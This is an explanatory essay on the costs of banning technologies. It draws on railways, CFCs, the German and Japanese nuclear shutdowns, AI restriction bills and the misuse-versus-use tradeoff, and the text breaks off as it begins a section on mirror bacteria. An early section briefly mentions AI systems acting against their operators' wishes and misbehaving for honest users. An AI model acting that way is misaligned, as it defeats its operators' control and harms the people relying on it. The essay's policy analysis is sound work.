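# Does banning a technology forfeit its benefits? The cost of prohibition and the case for restricting AI capabilities

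## The argument that a ban can cost little

Some people argue that banning a technology or line of research judged too dangerous can prevent most of the harm while giving up only a little of the benefit. They are answering the standard objection that a ban gives up the benefits along with the harms. Their reason is that users turn to something else and end up nearly as well off, while a person who wanted to do damage loses a tool that is hard to replace.

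A country clearly gives up little by banning biological weapons, because they have almost no civilian use. It is much less obvious that a ban would sacrifice little for a drug, a power source or a branch of computer science, and the argument has several steps, each of which can fail on its own.

A *prohibition*, or ban, forbids people to develop or use a technology, or to pursue a line of research, either permanently or until someone lifts it. A *restriction* is any limit on a technology, including a prohibition or a limit on who may use it, what they may use it for, or how fast it advances.

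### Kinds of restriction

A ban on use forbids an application without restricting the knowledge behind it, whereas a ban on research stops people from acquiring that knowledge. For example, Article VIII of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty on AI far more capable than humans, would prohibit several broad categories of AI research, including work on more efficient AI chips. The drafters' notes concede that such a ban is hard to carry out when private companies already hold much of the know-how.

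A moratorium is a ban that ends on a set date or when some condition is met. A speed limit lets a technology grow but caps its growth in a given period. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a cap that the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in. The model assumes that people learn about a technology both by scaling it up and by letting time pass. Scaling up risks an irreversible mistake, but waiting delays the gains.

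Finally, restricted access keeps the technology in use but limits who can use it. For example, a company might allow only security firms it has checked to use an AI model that finds software flaws, an arrangement known as vetted access.

Real proposals combine different kinds of restriction. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. According to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, it would permanently ban superintelligence and halt development of the most powerful AI systems until a new federal department has staff and safety rules. After that, companies would need federal approval before releasing an advanced model. The House version sets the threshold for an advanced system at 10²⁵ computing operations in training, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls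 for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. "No one is coming to take away your ChatGPT," Casar said. Existing services would continue, although nobody could modify or fine-tune a system above the threshold during the pause. People would mostly lose the next generation of models, whose value is harder to judge than that of current ones.

*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could keep the ability to restrain AI, describes a similar plan that would stop new frontier training but allow continued use of existing systems. It argues for acting this early because, once a dangerous model exists, a government has to watch even small clusters of chips that could run it, which is far harder than preventing the model from being trained. With many technologies, earlier restrictions are easier to enforce but also take away more benefits that have nothing to do with the danger.

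### Misuse, accidents and AI acting on its own

*Misuse* means intentionally using a technology to cause harm. A laboratory leak is an accident because nobody intended it. An AI system could also act against its operators' wishes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes this from misuse by where the harmful goal comes from. In misuse, the user supplies the goal, and the system may follow instructions perfectly.

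The same paper treats the harm that AI adds as relative to a baseline. What someone can do with AI's help depends on what they could do unaided, how capable the AI is, and what other tools and information they have. Anyone who claims that AI makes a poisoner more dangerous therefore needs to specify what tools and information the same poisoner would have without it.

Different restrictions address different harms. Checking customers' identities can help against criminals, but not against a model that misbehaves when an honest user runs it. The claim that a ban sacrifices few benefits is essentially about misuse, but many writers on AI worry at least as much about the other dangers. Later sections count all three dangers as harm where a source does.

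### The test

Call the total benefit of a technology *B* and its total harm *H*, in the same units and over the same period. A restriction removes some fraction of the benefit, the *benefit loss share* *b*, and prevents some fraction of the harm, the *harm reduction share* *h*. It pays when

*h* × *H* > *b* × *B*

Suppose *B* is 100 and *H* is 20. A ban with *b* = 0.15 and *h* = 0.8 loses 15 units of benefit and prevents 16 units of harm, so it is slightly better than no ban. If *b* is 0.6 instead, the ban loses 60 units of benefit and still prevents 16 units of harm. Even preventing all 20 units of harm would not make up for that loss.

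Dividing both sides gives a form that is easier to carry around: *h*/*b* must exceed *B*/*H*. In the example the technology does five times as much good as harm, so a ban has to cut harm by a share more than five times the share of benefit it removes. The cheap ban manages a ratio of about 5.3 and the costly one about 1.3. (Published ratios for weighing legitimate use against misuse come up later.)

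The argument depends on measuring *b* as the fall in *realised value*, which is the benefit people actually get after turning to whatever else is available. Suppose regulators ban a drug that is worth 100 to its patients, and the second-best drug, a *substitute*, would be worth 85 to them. Then *b* is 0.15. It isn't 1, because patients can still take the substitute, or 0, because the substitute is worth 15 less to them. Estimates of *h* should also account for substitutes, because people who mean harm have them too.

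For rare disasters, *H* is an expected value, so a one-in-a-hundred chance of losing 2,000 units counts the same as a certain loss of 20. Two people who agree on every fact about substitutes can therefore reach opposite conclusions about a ban if one thinks catastrophe is a hundred times more likely than the other does.

The inequality also leaves out the losses from enforcement, which spends money and sometimes reduces privacy. It doesn't show how losses are distributed either, so the total can look acceptable even when one group bears the whole loss, such as the patients for whom the second-best drug does nothing.

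### Five premises

To get from this test to the conclusion that banning a dangerous technology costs little, a person has to hold something like the following.

1. People can get most of the technology's benefits another way.
2. Misuse falls by a much larger share than benefits do.
3. Little depends on discoveries that the ban would prevent.
4. Governments can lift a mistaken ban, so the loss is only a delay.
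5. The ban binds the people who would do harm.

The premise about substitutes keeps *b* small. Kentaro Toyama of the University of Michigan School of Information stated it bluntly in 2019, when he called for legal bans and moratoriums on some emerging technologies and argued that there is no pressing need for most new digital technologies. He allowed that some innovations are almost completely positive, and named anaesthesia, electric light, radio and vaccines. This concession weakens his case somewhat, because radio was once an emerging technology too.

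A low *b* is not enough if *h* is also low, and the two tend to rise together. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a paper on giving cyber defenders early access to AI, accepts that tight limits on access cut misuse significantly, but the same limits slow innovation and can shut out defenders. Water utilities, schools and hospitals are attractive targets with little money for security, and they are unlikely to be among the first to get access to a restricted tool. The paper also warns of an "offensive overhang", in which an attacker steals or builds an equivalent model and defenders who never had access are worse off than before.

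Discoveries are harder to account for, because no one can list the ones that a ban prevents. A *spillover* is value that a discovery creates in later work by other people, often in unrelated fields. The Cato Institute's *No, We Shouldn't Ban AI Chatbots* objects that precaution also eliminates "solutions and applications we could never imagine right now". An estimate of *b* based only on present uses will omit these and be too low. Estimates of *H* omit unforeseen harms in the same way, so the objection does not rule out every ban. It is strongest against bans on research and bans on a *general-purpose technology* such as electricity, which most of the economy uses and which makes further inventions possible.

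Being able to lift a ban later does less to justify it than it seems to. Suppose the 100 units of benefit and 20 of harm arrive evenly over fifty years, and a ban kept in place throughout would forfeit 15 units of the benefit and prevent 16 of the harm. If a government lifts that ban after ten years, it forfeits only 3 units of benefit, but it also prevents only 3.2 of harm. Lifting a mistaken ban early limits the damage but doesn't make the ban a good one, and it assumes that the abandoned work can start again where it stopped.

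Even slight noncompliance is enough to matter. If some would-be wrongdoers are beyond the law's reach and *h* falls from 0.8 to 0.7, the ban in the example saves 14 units but still loses 15.

### Who has argued each side

Bill Joy, then chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, made the best-known modern statement of the argument in an essay for Wired (2000). He feared genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics because their products might copy themselves and because people might be able to cause mass destruction with knowledge alone, without rare materials or large plants. He rejected defensive shields as at least as dangerous as the things they would guard against. The alternative he saw left was what he called relinquishment, which meant limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

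Joy's precedent was the United States' decision to stop developing biological weapons without waiting for other countries to do the same. As he told it, the reasoning was that such weapons take enormous effort to create but are easy to copy, so American research would have ended up arming terrorists and hostile states. The case supports the fifth premise well, but it is an easy test of the first because there was so little civilian benefit to replace. Joy wrote that his three technologies, by contrast, do not divide clearly into commercial and military uses, and that checking compliance would require inspection on an unprecedented scale, with real losses of privacy.

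He accepted that giving them up would mean losing benefits, since genetic engineering promised cures for many diseases and better crops. His case rests on the size of *H*. He thought it was common sense to forgo some knowledge where extinction is possible. *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), a reply published within weeks, dismissed his thoughts about relinquishment as unrealistic.

Kevin Kelly, *Wired*'s founding executive editor, argued more fully for that dismissal in about 2006. For *The Futility of Prohibition*, he looked for every official ban on a specific technology by a nation, religion or culture in the last thousand years, and found about 40. Most did not last. He argued that a technology banned in one place thrives in another and later returns. He also plotted how long each ban lasted against the year it began, and found that bans have been getting shorter. He concluded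 that "prohibitions are in effect postponements".

The chart is weaker evidence than it looks because Kelly included only bans that had already ended. A ban that began in 1990 could have lasted at most sixteen years by the time he wrote, so any recent ban on the chart had to be short. The chart also excludes bans still in force, such as the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. If bans only postpone a technology, as Kelly concluded, they give poor protection against harm that never goes away, but a mistaken ban causes nothing worse than a delay, which is the fourth premise. Kelly acknowledged that a better replacement might turn up in the meantime.

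*Muddling along is more likely than dystopia*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, challenges the claim that banned technologies simply move elsewhere. Clusters of innovation are hard to build, according to the essay, and when regulation crushes one, it typically does not reappear in another country. Copying is much easier than inventing, so rules that stop an invention work better than rules that stop its spread. If this is right, the most effective bans are those on research, which are also the most likely to block unforeseen discoveries.

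Katja Grace, who works on AI forecasting at the research group AI Impacts, made a different argument against inevitability. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) listed technologies that she guessed had substantial economic value but that concerns about safety or ethics had held back. The list includes nuclear energy, fracking, geoengineering, human cloning and several kinds of medical research. She concluded that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people suppose. She also found it hard to take seriously the fear that AI research, once halted, would never restart. She thought narrow AI systems might deliver much of the hoped-for medical progress anyway, though she noted that others disagreed. She tentatively favored slowing AI but said she could go either way.

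Grace's list shows that restraint happens. It does not show that restraint is cheap, and some of it suggests the reverse. One of her entries is a US ban on human trials of vaccines against strep A, which ran from the 1970s to the 2000s while the bacterium killed some 500,000 people a year worldwide. How many of them a vaccine would have saved is unknown. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, a follow-up to the list, puts rough orders of magnitude on three cases:

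| Technology held back | Estimated value forgone |
|---|---|
| Geoengineering | $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year |
| Vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers, for COVID-19 | $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to 1 million lives |

These are guesses, and the highest is ten times the lowest, but even the lowest is large. Even some of the firmest advocates of stopping AI agree that restricting a technology often does more harm than good. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, part of the online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, cites drug and housing rules as proof that governments can slow things down. It adds that the US drug regulator probably kills far more people by delay than it saves.

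Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, has gone furthest in counting technologies that states or companies delayed, abandoned or never built. Examples in his August 2022 essay for Verfassungsblog, a legal forum, include nuclear-powered aircraft, radiological weapons and most of the thirty-odd nuclear weapons programmes that states have started or considered. His working list held about 160 candidates, though he noted that many still needed much more investigation. He suspects that even this is an undercount, because a weapon that nobody built leaves little trace.

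Maas's count of 160 is consistent with Kelly's 40 because Kelly counted official bans, while Maas counted restraint for any reason, including cost, bureaucratic infighting and doubts that the technology would work. Projects abandoned for those reasons are weak evidence of how much benefit a deliberate ban would forfeit. Maas also cautioned that several features that made past restraint easier, such as a long development period with no profitable product along the way, are missing or weaker for AI.

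The question is now a practical one for AI. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic said that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. It also promised to wait 14 days before using a new *frontier model* (one at or near the highest capability existing at the time) for research on more capable successors. OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, though its leaders Altman, Brockman and Sutskever had earlier called stopping superintelligence "unintuitively risky and difficult" in *Governance of superintelligence*. The Sanders and Casar bill is before committees in both houses of Congress. The Standard reports that a Trump administration order rules out mandatory licensing before new models are released, and that critics expect a slowdown to weaken American competitiveness.

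## Substitutes: how much value disappears with the technology

The loss from a ban is the value of the world with the technology minus the value of the world without it, once people have adapted by buying something else, moving, changing jobs or going without. This is usually far less than the total value of everything they do with the technology. *Social savings* (Leunig 2010), a review of how economic historians value inventions, gives the example of a million people who each pay $8 for something that used to cost $10. They spend $8 million on it, and it may be worth much more than that to them. But if a government banned the cheaper way of making it, they would lose at most $2 million, because they could go back to paying $10. That $2 million is the invention's *marginal* value, meaning what it adds to a world that already has the older method.

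Heavy use is therefore weak evidence of how much people would lose from a ban. Someone who defends a technology by pointing out that half the country relies on it still has to explain what those people would use instead.

### Fogel's canals

The best-known attempt to measure a loss of this kind concerns American railways. Until the 1960s, most historians assumed that railways had created the modern American economy. Fogel's 1962 article, *Railroads in American Economic Growth*, describes how canals closed one after another because they could not compete with railways.

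Robert Fogel, then a young economic historian, accepted all this and denied that it settled the question. If railways had done exactly what canals did and been very slightly cheaper, they would have taken all the traffic and been worth almost nothing to the country. He proposed measuring the *social saving* instead. This is the cost of shipping a year's goods between the same places without railways, minus what it actually cost to ship them. In symbols,

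social saving = (*P*₀ − *P*₁) × *Q*₁

where *P*₁ is the price with the new technology, *P*₀ the price without it, and *Q*₁ the quantity people buy when they have it.

*Railroads and American Economic Growth* (Donaldson and Hornbeck, 2013) describes Fogel's method. He chose the year 1890, when the gross national product (GNP) of the United States was about $12 billion, and began with farm goods shipped long distances from nine markets in the Midwest to ninety in the East and South. Without railroads, boats could have carried these goods along rivers, lakes and canals. The freight bill would have nearly doubled, but it was small to begin with, so the increase was no more than $73 million.

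Railways were harder to replace for getting crops from the farm to the nearest market, because many farmers would have needed wagons, which were very expensive over any distance. The formula doesn't work for remote farms, since carting a crop could cost more than the crop was worth, and no farmer would pay that. So Fogel assumed that all farmland more than 40 miles from navigable water would go out of use, and counted the rent on that land as the loss. For farms closer to water, he counted the extra cost of transport.

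| Part of the farm trade | Most that the country could lose in a year | Share of GNP |
|---|---|---|
| Midwest to East and South | $73 million | 0.6% |
| Farms within 40 miles of water | $94 million | 0.8% |
| Farmland farther from water | $154 million | 1.3% |
| Total | $321 million | 2.7% |

Fogel then considered how the country could have adapted further. He checked routes and gradients as a canal engineer would, and concluded that 37 more canals, 5,000 miles in all, would have been worth building if there had been no railways. These would have cut the loss on local farm trade by about 30%. Leunig reports that with better roads as well, that part of the loss could fall to as little as 0.8% of GNP. Finally, Fogel extended his estimate, rather crudely, to other freight but not passengers. Even without the new canals, the total loss was at most 4.7% of GNP, and he concluded that railways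 had not been indispensable.

The result depends heavily on the waterways. Fogel also estimated that if wagons had been the only alternative, the social saving would have been more than a third of national income. Dividing 4.7% by that figure suggests a benefit loss share *b* of around 0.14. The true share was probably higher, because both figures assume that people would have shipped the same goods at any price, which inflates the wagon figure much more than the 4.7%.

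Albert Fishlow, studying the same question at the time, found that the busy trunk lines produced only 8% of the total saving, because they mostly ran where boats already went. The valuable railways were those that replaced wagons. A ban on trunk lines alone would have affected a lot of traffic but cost the country fairly little.

### Why later estimates are larger

Fogel thought of his figure as an upper limit. People ship and travel less when prices rise, but the formula applies the higher price to the original amount of shipping and travel. If shipments fell by 1% for every 1% rise in price, his figure for farm goods would be 28% lower. The error can be much bigger when an invention makes something drastically cheaper. Travel by stage coach cost at least eight times as much as travel by train in England and Wales in 1865, and Leunig calculates that the formula would overstate passengers'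 gains by a factor of about four and a half.

However, the formula counts only what shippers save. Paul David objected in 1969 that cheap transport also lets other businesses grow, and that bigger businesses often have lower costs. He suggested that the benefits might be ten times the social saving, though he named no industry where this had happened. Leunig offers a plausible example, the mail-order company Sears, whose 1897 catalogue ran to 786 pages. Sears could sell on that scale only because railways let it deliver quickly and reliably all over the country, and canals would have been a poor substitute.

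Donaldson and Hornbeck also studied farming but measured the loss differently. They calculated the cheapest freight route between every pair of counties and used these routes to work out how easily each county could trade with the rest of the country. They then looked at how land prices changed as the railways spread between 1870 and 1890. They estimated that removing every railway in 1890 would have reduced the value of American farmland by 63.5%, an annual loss of 3.4% of GNP (3.2% in the published version). This is only a little more than Fogel's 2.7%, but their method could not have produced an estimate above 5.35%, the cost of losing all the country's farmland. They also estimated that Fogel's canals would have made up only 13% of the loss, because railways ran close to far more farms than canals could have reached.

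Hornbeck and Rotemberg (2024) made the big change in *Growth Off the Rails* by studying manufacturing. Using census records, they found that factories in a typical county spent about 80 cents on materials, labour and capital for every dollar of goods they sold. They took this as a sign that factories were too small, perhaps because owners charged high markups or could not borrow enough to expand.

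Suppose that dearer freight makes such a factory cut its output by $10. It frees up $8 worth of workers and materials, which can go elsewhere, and the other $2 is simply lost. Fogel had assumed that an extra dollar of inputs always produces exactly a dollar of output, in which case this loss doesn't exist. Hornbeck and Rotemberg added it up across the whole economy. The total depends on how many people would have lived in the United States without railways, which nobody knows, so they tried several answers:

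| US population in 1890 without railways | Fall in national productivity | Fall in workers' living standards |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.5% | 32.7% |
| 33% lower | 14% | 22% |
| 51% lower | 20% | 13% |
| 66% lower | 26.7% | None |

These productivity losses are in addition to the extra freight costs that Fogel counted. Adding even the smallest loss, 5.5%, to his 2.7% gives a total about three times his estimate.

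The additional loss depends on an assumed gap between what inputs cost and what they produce, and it disappears if that gap is zero. If the gap exists only in manufacturing and not in farming, the estimate falls from 26.7% to 16.5%. For land, Hornbeck and Rotemberg estimate an annual loss of 3.5% of GNP, close to the earlier figure.

The 26.7% comes from a scenario in which workers are no worse off because two-thirds of the population isn't there, so it doesn't measure the share of income that Americans would have lost. Many of the missing people would have stayed in Europe and produced something there, so the world's loss would have been smaller. The scenario with an unchanged population is closer to what people usually mean by the cost of a ban. Productivity falls much less, but everybody crowds into the places that boats can reach, goods cost more, and workers' living standards fall by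 about a third. That is a severe loss, and it is hard to reconcile with Fogel's conclusion.

A calculation like Fogel's can greatly understate the value of a general-purpose technology. Hornbeck and Rotemberg find similar gaps in modern American data, so the problem isn't confined to the nineteenth century. Profits are no better a guide to the value a ban would forfeit, because the railway companies captured only about 7% of the social return on their investment.

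### Refrigerants

The phase-out of chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, is probably the best case for the premise. In the 1980s these chemicals cooled refrigerators and car air conditioners, and industry used them to make foam and clean circuit boards. But they destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to halve the use of CFCs. They later agreed to phase them out completely, by 1996 in rich countries.

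The expected cost of avoiding each kilogram of CFCs fell as the target got stricter. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that halving CFC use would cost about $3.55 per kilogram avoided. By 1993 the target was to eliminate CFCs, and the estimate had dropped to about $2.45. Both figures are forecasts, not records of what companies spent, and the total cost may not have fallen, since the later target covered many more kilograms. The lower cost per kilogram is still surprising, because one would expect each further cut to be harder than the last. Some users didn't need a replacement chemical. Electronics firms, for example, learned to clean circuit boards with water or to solder them in a way that needed no cleaning.

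The treaty seems to have spurred the development of CFC substitutes, rather than governments signing it because substitutes were already on their way. Chemical companies had looked for alternatives in the 1970s but largely stopped around 1980, when further regulation seemed unlikely. DuPont, the biggest producer, resumed its search in 1986, when a treaty began to look possible. The economist Eugenie Dugoua later compared patents and scientific articles on CFC substitutes with those on other hazardous chemicals, and found that work on the substitutes increased greatly after the treaty. This suggests that the ban itself made *b* smaller, and that an estimate based on the products on sale in 1985 would have been too high.

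Counting on similar substitutes for other banned technologies would be rash. Chemists already knew of the compound that replaced CFCs in most car air conditioners, but lacked a cheap way to make it in bulk. The treaty also gave poorer countries more time and exempted essential uses such as asthma inhalers, so few people had to give up CFCs before they had an alternative. Many of the new refrigerants are themselves powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to cut back on those too.

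### Nuclear power

Germany and Japan also found a substitute for nuclear power. They burned more coal, gas and oil, which kept most of the electricity flowing but did a lot of damage.

In March 2011 a tsunami wrecked Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. Within months Germany had closed eight of its seventeen reactors for good and decided to close the rest by 2022. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, estimated what would have happened if the reactors had stayed open. They trained a machine-learning model on records of German electricity production from 2010 to 2017, along with demand, fuel prices and the weather. The model predicted each power plant's hourly output with and without the closures, and the difference is the estimated effect.

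Germany's reactor closures made other power plants run more. Nuclear output was 53 terawatt-hours a year lower than it would have been without the closures. Hard coal made up more than half of the difference, and imports and gas much of the rest. Renewable capacity more than doubled over those years, but much of it would have been built anyway because the government already guaranteed renewable producers a good price. A simple before-and-after comparison would therefore have given the misleading impression that wind and solar replaced the reactors.

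Jarvis and colleagues put the cost of Germany's nuclear phase-out at about $12 billion a year. Of this, $8.7 billion comes from more than 1,100 additional deaths a year from air pollution, each valued at $7.9 million, and $1.8 billion is for carbon emissions. The estimate for deaths is the less certain of the two. It fell by about half when the researchers used readings from pollution monitors instead of reported emissions and counted only people living within 20 kilometres of a plant. The journal version, *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out* (2022), gives a total of €3 billion to €8 billion a year. Deschenes (2022), in *Out of phase*, reports that the shift to coal and imports continued through 2019, and that this finding holds even if the closures sped up investment in renewables.

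Closing the reactors also reduced the risk of an accident and the amount of waste to store. According to Jarvis and colleagues, even the largest estimates of these benefits are far below $12 billion a year. In terms of the test, *h* × *H* was smaller than *b* × *B*, so the ban did more harm than good. A major accident would have to be far more likely than the usual estimates imply to change this result, because the deaths from coal happen every year.

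In a 2015 survey, 81% of Germans still supported the policy. Deschenes suggests that this is partly because people can easily picture a nuclear accident, whereas it is hard to trace a death from air pollution to a particular power station. He adds that the estimates leave out the cost of depending on Russia, which supplied more than half of Germany's imported hard coal and natural gas by 2022, the year it invaded Ukraine.

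Japan moved faster and depended more on nuclear power, which had supplied about 30% of its electricity. Within 14 months of the accident, it had no reactors running. Utilities restarted old plants and imported fuel to run them, which cost an extra 3.1 trillion yen or so a year, or 0.65% of GDP. Electricity prices rose by 38% in the Tokyo region but by only about 15% in regions that had used little nuclear power.

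Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, used these regional differences to test whether higher electricity prices cause deaths. They followed the 21 largest Japanese cities month by month from 2007 to 2014. When prices rose, households used less electricity, especially in winter, when most rely on it for heating. Freezing weather raises the death rate, and the increase was larger where electricity had become more expensive. Higher prices had no such effect in mild weather, as one would expect if the deaths came from cold homes.

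They estimated 1,280 extra deaths in those cities over four years, or more than 4,500 if the rest of the country responded the same way. They compared this with 1,232 deaths from the evacuation around Fukushima and a projected 130 from radiation, and concluded that stopping nuclear power had contributed to more deaths than the accident.

That conclusion relies on extending the result to places that the researchers did not study, because the count for the 21 cities alone is slightly below the toll of the accident. Part of the price increase also came from oil, which passed $100 a barrel in 2012. The abstract of the revised paper, *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (2021), still reports the winter deaths but no longer compares them with the accident. On the other hand, the estimate leaves out air pollution from the extra fuel, which was the main harm in Germany.

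The comparison with Fukushima is also the wrong one for judging the shutdown, because closing reactors in 2012 could not save anyone from an accident in 2011. The relevant comparison is with the number of people who would have died in later accidents if Japan had kept its reactors running, perhaps with better flood defences. Neidell and colleagues do not estimate this number.

Higher prices may have done less harm than the campaign to save electricity. Supply was short, so the government asked people to use less, above all in summer. It set savings targets of up to 15%, told households to keep their air conditioners at 28°C, and suggested fans instead. In *Energy Saving May Kill*, He and Tanaka (2023) compared regions with different targets and found that hot days became deadlier where the targets were higher. They estimate about 7,710 premature deaths a year across the country. That is several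 times the toll from prices, and most of the deaths came in summer, when Neidell and colleagues found no effect from prices. The two results are compatible, since prices explain only 10% to 30% of the fall in electricity use and the rest came mainly from appeals and social pressure. Even without reactors, the government could probably have prevented some of these deaths by exempting elderly people from its advice on air conditioning. But a country that loses a large source of power within about a year is bound to make up part of the loss by using less electricity.

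### How rough the estimates of forgone value are

Few bans have been studied this closely. The AI Impacts figures for geoengineering, nuclear power and vaccine trials come from its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which collects cases where someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of possible harm to others. The project lists CFCs as a candidate case but has not yet investigated it.

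The project's figures are rough, and its own pages do not quite match. Its table puts the yearly loss on nuclear power at no more than $10 billion, but its summary of the same research, *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, gives tens of billions in some cases. The larger figure seems closer for Japan, where replacement fuel alone cost roughly $30 billion a year at the exchange rates of the time. For COVID-19 vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers, the summary puts the loss at "billions or trillions of dollars", a range wide enough to support almost any view of whether the caution was worthwhile.

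Estimates vary partly because they depend on a guess about what the technology would have become. Nuclear plants got cheaper as companies built more of them, until about 1970, when regulation and protests began to slow construction. AI Impacts says safety rules have made American plants ten times as expensive to build. If plants would have kept getting cheaper, the loss is far greater than today's prices suggest, but nobody can observe what they would have cost.

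AI Impacts itself worries instead that it often isn't clear who could have profited. Cleaner air from nuclear power, for instance, benefits everyone a little but no company very much. This weakens the claim that anyone resisted a great temptation, but it doesn't reduce the loss to society, which is what *b* measures.

### Judging the next-best option

Even when substitutes exist, the size of the loss depends on what the best one costs, how soon people can have it and what harm it does. This applies to an older AI model used in place of a newer one as much as to a canal.

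A substitute that does the whole job at a higher price often preserves much of a technology's value, and it can be much better than a cheap one that does only part of the job. Hornbeck and Rotemberg estimate that if railways had charged double, the country would have kept about two-thirds of the productivity it would have lost without them. Fogel's extra canals would have prevented only 12% of that loss, because they would have reached too few places.

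A substitute can provide the same benefit as a banned technology but later, so that the delay is the entire loss. Ordinary trials led to the same COVID-19 vaccines that trials using deliberate infection would have tested, but perhaps a month or more later, in the middle of a pandemic. For a less urgent product, a month would hardly matter. Announcing a ban in advance helps reduce the delay, as it did with refrigerants, because people can look for a replacement while they still have the original.

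Any harm the substitute does counts against the ban, and even a small amount can change whether the ban is worthwhile. In the opening example, one ban prevented 16 units of harm and gave up 15 units of benefit. If the substitute did even 2 units of harm, that ban would do more harm than good.

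## How much misuse a ban prevents for each benefit it removes

The second premise is that a ban reduces misuse by a much larger share than it reduces benefits. Even if a ban leaves honest users nearly as well off as before, it is still a bad one if criminals are also nearly as well off.

### The Misuse-Use Tradeoff

*Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) offers a way to weigh the misuse a restriction on AI prevents against the benefits it removes, and the method works equally well for other technologies. It begins with the Misuse Chain, in which someone acquires the capability to do harm and misuses it, the misuse hurts people, and society responds. A government can step in at any of these points. Suppose a fraudster uses a language model to write emails that trick office workers into giving up their passwords. A regulator could limit who may use the model, email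 providers could filter out the messages, or the police could prosecute the fraudster afterwards.

Limits on capabilities tend to be the bluntest of these measures because they apply so early, when it's hard to tell good uses from bad ones. A question about how to break into a computer network could come from a thief or from the person whose job is to protect it. Nearly every attempt to stop bad uses therefore hinders some good ones. Anderljung and Hazell call this the *Misuse-Use Tradeoff* and suggest judging it with two ratios.

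The *Value Ratio* compares the harm from all misuses with the value of all legitimate uses, so it is *H*/*B*:

Value Ratio = (number of misuses / number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse / average value of a use)

If there is one misuse for every thousand uses, and the average misuse does 200 times as much harm as the average use does good, the Value Ratio is 0.2, as in the opening example.

The *Targetedness Ratio* measures how much harder a restriction hits misuse than use. The paper defines it in two ways that contradict each other. In the prose it is the percentage fall in the value of uses divided by the percentage fall in harm, or *b*/*h*, so a well-aimed restriction would get a low score. The formula is the other way up:

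Targetedness Ratio = (% of misuses caught / % of uses caught by mistake) × (average effect on those misuses / average effect on those uses)

This is *h*/*b*, which must be what Anderljung and Hazell intended, because they later describe restrictions that barely affect legitimate use as having a high Targetedness Ratio. They multiply the Targetedness Ratio by the Value Ratio, and the product exceeds 1 exactly when *h* × *H* > *b* × *B*. At a Value Ratio of 0.2, *h*/*b* must exceed 5, as before.

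A ratio of five is a demanding standard. One of the paper's examples is a tool from OpenAI that correctly flagged 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human text, a ratio of about 2.9. The tool detected AI writing rather than misuse, but a filter that blocked misuses and legitimate uses at those rates would be worthwhile only if the misuses did more than a third as much harm as the legitimate uses did good.

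Some restrictions do far better because honest users gain from them. Anderljung and Hazell cite an estimate that people would receive 300 times as much spam if companies did not invest in blocking it. That much spam would make email much less useful, so spam filters have a negative *b*. Other restrictions can do worse. If fear of misuse keeps academics away from the most advanced AI models, fewer people look for the models' faults.

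### Wrongdoers have substitutes too

A complete ban applies to every use and misuse, so the first half of the formula equals 1. The result then depends only on the second half, which compares the harm prevented when a wrongdoer loses the technology with the benefit lost when an honest user does. Both amounts depend on what people can use instead.

If honest users can find something nearly as good as the banned technology, perhaps wrongdoers can too. If both groups can replace the same share of what they lost, *h* equals *b*, and the ban is worthwhile only if the technology was doing more harm than good. For any other technology, the case for a ban depends on harmful uses having fewer alternatives than good ones.

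They may need to have far fewer. For a technology that does five times as much good as harm, a complete ban breaks even at these points:

| Share of the benefit that honest users can replace | *b* | Lowest *h* that breaks even | Most of the harm that wrongdoers can replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 0.02 | 0.10 | 90% |
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.25 | 75% |
| 85% | 0.15 | 0.75 | 25% |
| 80% | 0.20 | 1.00 | None |

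If honest users can replace less than 80% of this technology's benefit, a ban is not worthwhile, even if it prevents all the harm. If they can replace 98%, a ban is worthwhile even when wrongdoers can still get most of what they want by other means. A small improvement in honest users' substitutes therefore makes a ban much easier to justify.

Wrongdoers have some advantages over legitimate users in finding substitutes for a banned technology. They can buy on the black market and ignore licences, whereas a hospital has to use approved equipment that works with everything else it owns. A thief who loses one tool can also take up a different kind of theft. But someone who wants to kill a million people has few methods to choose from, and most of them are difficult. Bans are therefore more likely to pass this test when they target the means of mass killing than when they target the tools of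 ordinary crime.

Regulators can also restrict something that wrongdoers need and most honest users don't. In 2021 two researchers changed their drug-discovery software to reward toxicity instead of penalising it. Within a few hours, on a 2015 laptop, it listed more than 40,000 toxic molecules, some of which it predicted to be deadlier than known nerve agents. Banning such software would hold back medicine, and a determined poisoner could rebuild it from public data but would still need to make the molecule. Anderljung and Hazell therefore think that measures such as screening chemical orders for dangerous compounds probably matter even more than limits on the software. Few honest customers want a nerve agent, so screening has a small *b*, and someone with only a computer can't easily get around it.

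### Mirror bacteria

Mirror bacteria are probably the best example of a technology whose ban would give up few benefits. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth builds its DNA from right-handed components and its proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would do the reverse. None exists, as far as anyone knows, and ordinary bacteria could not evolve into one because they would have to flip all their molecules at once. But scientists might eventually be able to build one.

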